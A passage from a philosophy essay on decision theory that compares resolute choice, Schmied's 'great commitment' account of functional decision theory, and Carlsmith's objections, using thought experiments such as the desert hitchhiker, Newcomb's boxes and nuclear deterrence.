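Someone can also accept the causal theorist's judgement of an isolated act and still think the agent has a reason to keep to her plan. Edward McClennen defended this idea, which he called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He contrasted resolute agents with "sophisticated" ones, who predict what they will later want and consider only plans they expect to carry out. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would otherwise have chosen differently. A resolute Eve could decide to stop after ten pieces of apple and refuse the eleventh, although it would add a little to her total. She would do better than a sophisticated Eve without having to pay for anything that forced her to stop.

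Meacham distinguishes two kinds of binding. An agent may have an extra option, such as signing a contract, that takes her directly to the result of a plan, or she may have the willpower to do whatever she planned. Willpower doesn't help an agent who always follows standard decision theory, because she would carry out a plan that agrees with the theory anyway, and she would have to stop following the theory to carry out any other. Resolute choice therefore requires her to depart from CDT or EDT when she acts, even if she used one of them to choose her plan.

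Bermúdez (2010) objects that resolute choice looks compelling to someone assessing the whole sequence, who can see that the resolute agent does best, but has to guide an agent acting within that sequence. The agent at the cash machine is deciding whether to hand over $1,000, and she needs a reason that applies to her there.

One possible reason is that her earlier decision has authority over her. *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* (Ferrero, 2010) says that an agent who has made a decision about the future remains in rational control when she later acts, rather than being forced to act by a mechanism the decision set off. The earlier decision seems to have rational authority over what she does. If that is right, keeping a resolution is unlike acting under Parfit's drug. It is still unclear how much authority a decision keeps when its purpose has failed. Most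 people will get up early because they resolved to, but would stay in bed if they learned that the train they meant to catch wasn't running.

### Recasting FDT as commitment

Schmied's 2026 proposal applies the idea of commitment to everything FDT's supporters say about ignoring observations. Everyone agrees that an agent should bind herself against blackmail if she can do so before anyone predicts her. He therefore suggests that people should make a single general commitment, as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. He calls this the "great commitment". Decision theory would still be the study of which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" would be the study of what the great commitment covers.

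An agent who has made the commitment pays the driver. She regrets losing the $1,000 and agrees that paying is irrational as an isolated act. Faced with Bomb\*, she works out what her past self would have committed to and takes Left. Schmied thinks this makes her choice easier to understand than the claim that burning to death is rational. He regards whether a person could really act this way as an empirical question, but he thinks people already influence their later selves through decisions, such as resolving to get up early.

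Schmied also describes the agent reaching for the safe box and being unable to take it. If she literally can't take it, the commitment is a mechanism like the drug, and there is no point in asking what she should do. If she can, she needs the kind of authority Ferrero describes. Schmied speaks of loyalty to one's past self, which suggests that she can, but he doesn't explain why loyalty should outweigh an agonising death.

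Schmied calls the advice to make the great commitment tautologically good. That is doubtful when a predictor has already acted. Suppose Omega tossed its coin and made its prediction yesterday, and the agent makes her commitment today. Her commitment can't have caused yesterday's prediction, so if the coin landed tails, it will cost her $100 and gain her nothing. By causal standards, she has reason to commit only with regard to predictions that others make after her commitment. Schmied answers that practically nobody has been predicting people's earlier selves closely enough for this to matter. He may be right, but then the value of the commitment depends on which predictors exist.

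The proposal also doesn't cover all of FDT. Schmied leaves disputes about counterfactuals, such as how closely another agent's choice depends on one's own, to decision theory. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay shows why commitment may be the wrong explanation for some of these cases. He imagines an AI system and a perfect copy of it, running on identical inputs in separate rooms. Each can take $1,000 for itself or send the other $1,000,000. Whatever one writes on its whiteboard will also appear on the other's. He thinks sending the money is obviously right, because the only possible outcomes are that both send it or both take the $1,000. This argument doesn't rely on either copy having a duty to keep an earlier promise, and it is as good after the copying as before it.

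### Which earlier self counts

A theory on which the agent defers to an earlier self has to specify which one. Carlsmith asks how far back the agent should go. Many people have abandoned religious beliefs they held as children, and few of them would want to follow the policies they would have chosen then. Going back before birth doesn't help, because it is unclear what a person who had not yet learned anything would believe, even about logic.

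The agent may also never have been in the position that the theory requires. Nesov's agent, for example, may never have known about the game without also knowing the result. Someone could imagine an earlier self who knew only the right things, but Carlsmith doesn't know what should determine which things those are. It also isn't obvious what such a self would choose. It might commit the hitchhiker to paying the driver, or to refusing even a free ride, so that her younger self would have been less willing to take foolish trips into the desert.

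Possibilities the agent never considered are a problem for loyalty. If her commitment covers only what she foresaw, she owes Omega nothing when its game comes as a complete surprise. If it covers whatever she would have decided had she considered the matter, she is following a decision that nobody made. Schmied treats ordinary dispositions and rules as imperfect approximations of an updateless agent, who works out afresh in each situation what it would have been best to precommit to. But then her reason for acting is the merit of the policy, as it is for Meacham and Dai, rather than her past commitment to it. The great commitment might still solve the problem, since the agent did resolve to honour decisions of this kind. But someone who receives a blackmail letter the moment she comes into existence has made no such resolution. Schmied prefers a metaphysical justification and thinks that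 the commitment framing ultimately fails without one.

### Knowingly taking the lower payoff

All the theories that recommend paying the driver violate Guaranteed Payoffs, MacAskill's principle that an agent who is certain of the result of each option should choose the option with the best result. Carlsmith finds the principle attractive but doesn't think violating it is a decisive objection. He would be happy to pay the driver. While still in the desert, he would even be willing to attach to his arm a bomb that would go off in the city if he didn't pay. He asks why, if he would go to that trouble, he shouldn't learn to make and keep commitments without the bomb, since this takes less effort and works even when he doesn't have one.

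This is a good reason to learn the skill before going into the desert. Someone who thinks the rescued hitchhiker should keep her money can accept it, since she would have accepted the bomb too. Carlsmith has another argument, aimed at people who take only box B when it is opaque but take both boxes when it is transparent. He imagines that the agent's great-grandfather was the predictor and left the boxes in the family attic. She brings box B downstairs, leaves the $1,000 behind and opens the box. She now knows what it held and can still go back for the $1,000. By Guaranteed Payoffs, she should do so whether she found a million dollars or nothing. If her great-grandfather foresaw that she would go back, he left box B empty.

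An evidential theorist can therefore lose the million in the ordinary problem if she can change her mind after looking. She could avoid this if she locked the attic and threw away the key, or if the offer ended as soon as she took one box, because she would then never have to turn down money she can see. The argument shows that the reason for taking one box can disappear when she opens it, but not that everyone who takes one opaque box must reject Guaranteed Payoffs.

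Carlsmith's deterrence example is harder to treat as a puzzle about money. Aliens want to conquer the Earth intact. A person has a button that would destroy it, and the aliens will invade only if they predict that she won't press it. She would rather live under the aliens than die, but would much rather be free. The invasion has begun, and she must decide whether to press the button. Leaders with nuclear weapons face a similar conflict. Threatening to retaliate may prevent an attack, but retaliating after one would only add to the deaths. A commenter on MacAskill's critique noted that governments are often transparent enough for others to judge whether they will keep a commitment. These examples show that policies and acts can conflict without a superhuman predictor, but they don't make pressing the button look any better once deterrence has failed.

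### How much of the dispute is verbal

Carlsmith thinks that little may remain to argue about in the hitchhiker's case. Everyone agrees that it is better to be someone who pays, that she should bind herself if she can, and that paying gains her nothing once she is in the city. The remaining question, he says, is whether to call the payment "rational" or an irrational act that follows from a rational disposition. He leans towards anti-realism about rationality, the view that there is no independent fact about what it requires. He would rather know what a choice involves and what follows from it than whether it counts as rational. He also admits that he switches between calling it crazy to defect against a perfect copy and dismissing the word "rational" when someone challenges his view.

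One way to test this is to stop using the word "rational" and see whether anyone would act differently. If a hitchhiker has a settled disposition to pay, MacAskill will call her act irrational and Yudkowsky and Soares will call it rational, but she pays in either case, so they disagree mostly about what to call the act. Schmied's committed agent also behaves like an FDT agent wherever the great commitment applies.

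Now suppose that someone in the city offers her a free pill that would remove the disposition, and that nobody will ever test her again. By Global CDT she should take it, because it would save her $1,000 and the disposition has no further use. A functional theorist would refuse, because the driver's decision depended on whether she would end up paying. If the driver could foresee the offer, only someone who would turn down the pill could honestly have promised to pay. A committed agent can take the pill if her commitment only made it psychologically hard to keep the money. But if the commitment gave her a reason to pay, she would still have that reason after taking the pill, and would just find it easier to ignore.

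The disagreement also matters in practice to someone with no settled disposition. If she receives a blackmail letter and has never thought about blackmail, she can't decide what to do by asking which disposition produced her choice. Schwarz would tell her to pay a dollar to avoid ruin, while Yudkowsky and Soares would tell her to refuse if the blackmailer was accurate enough at predicting her response.
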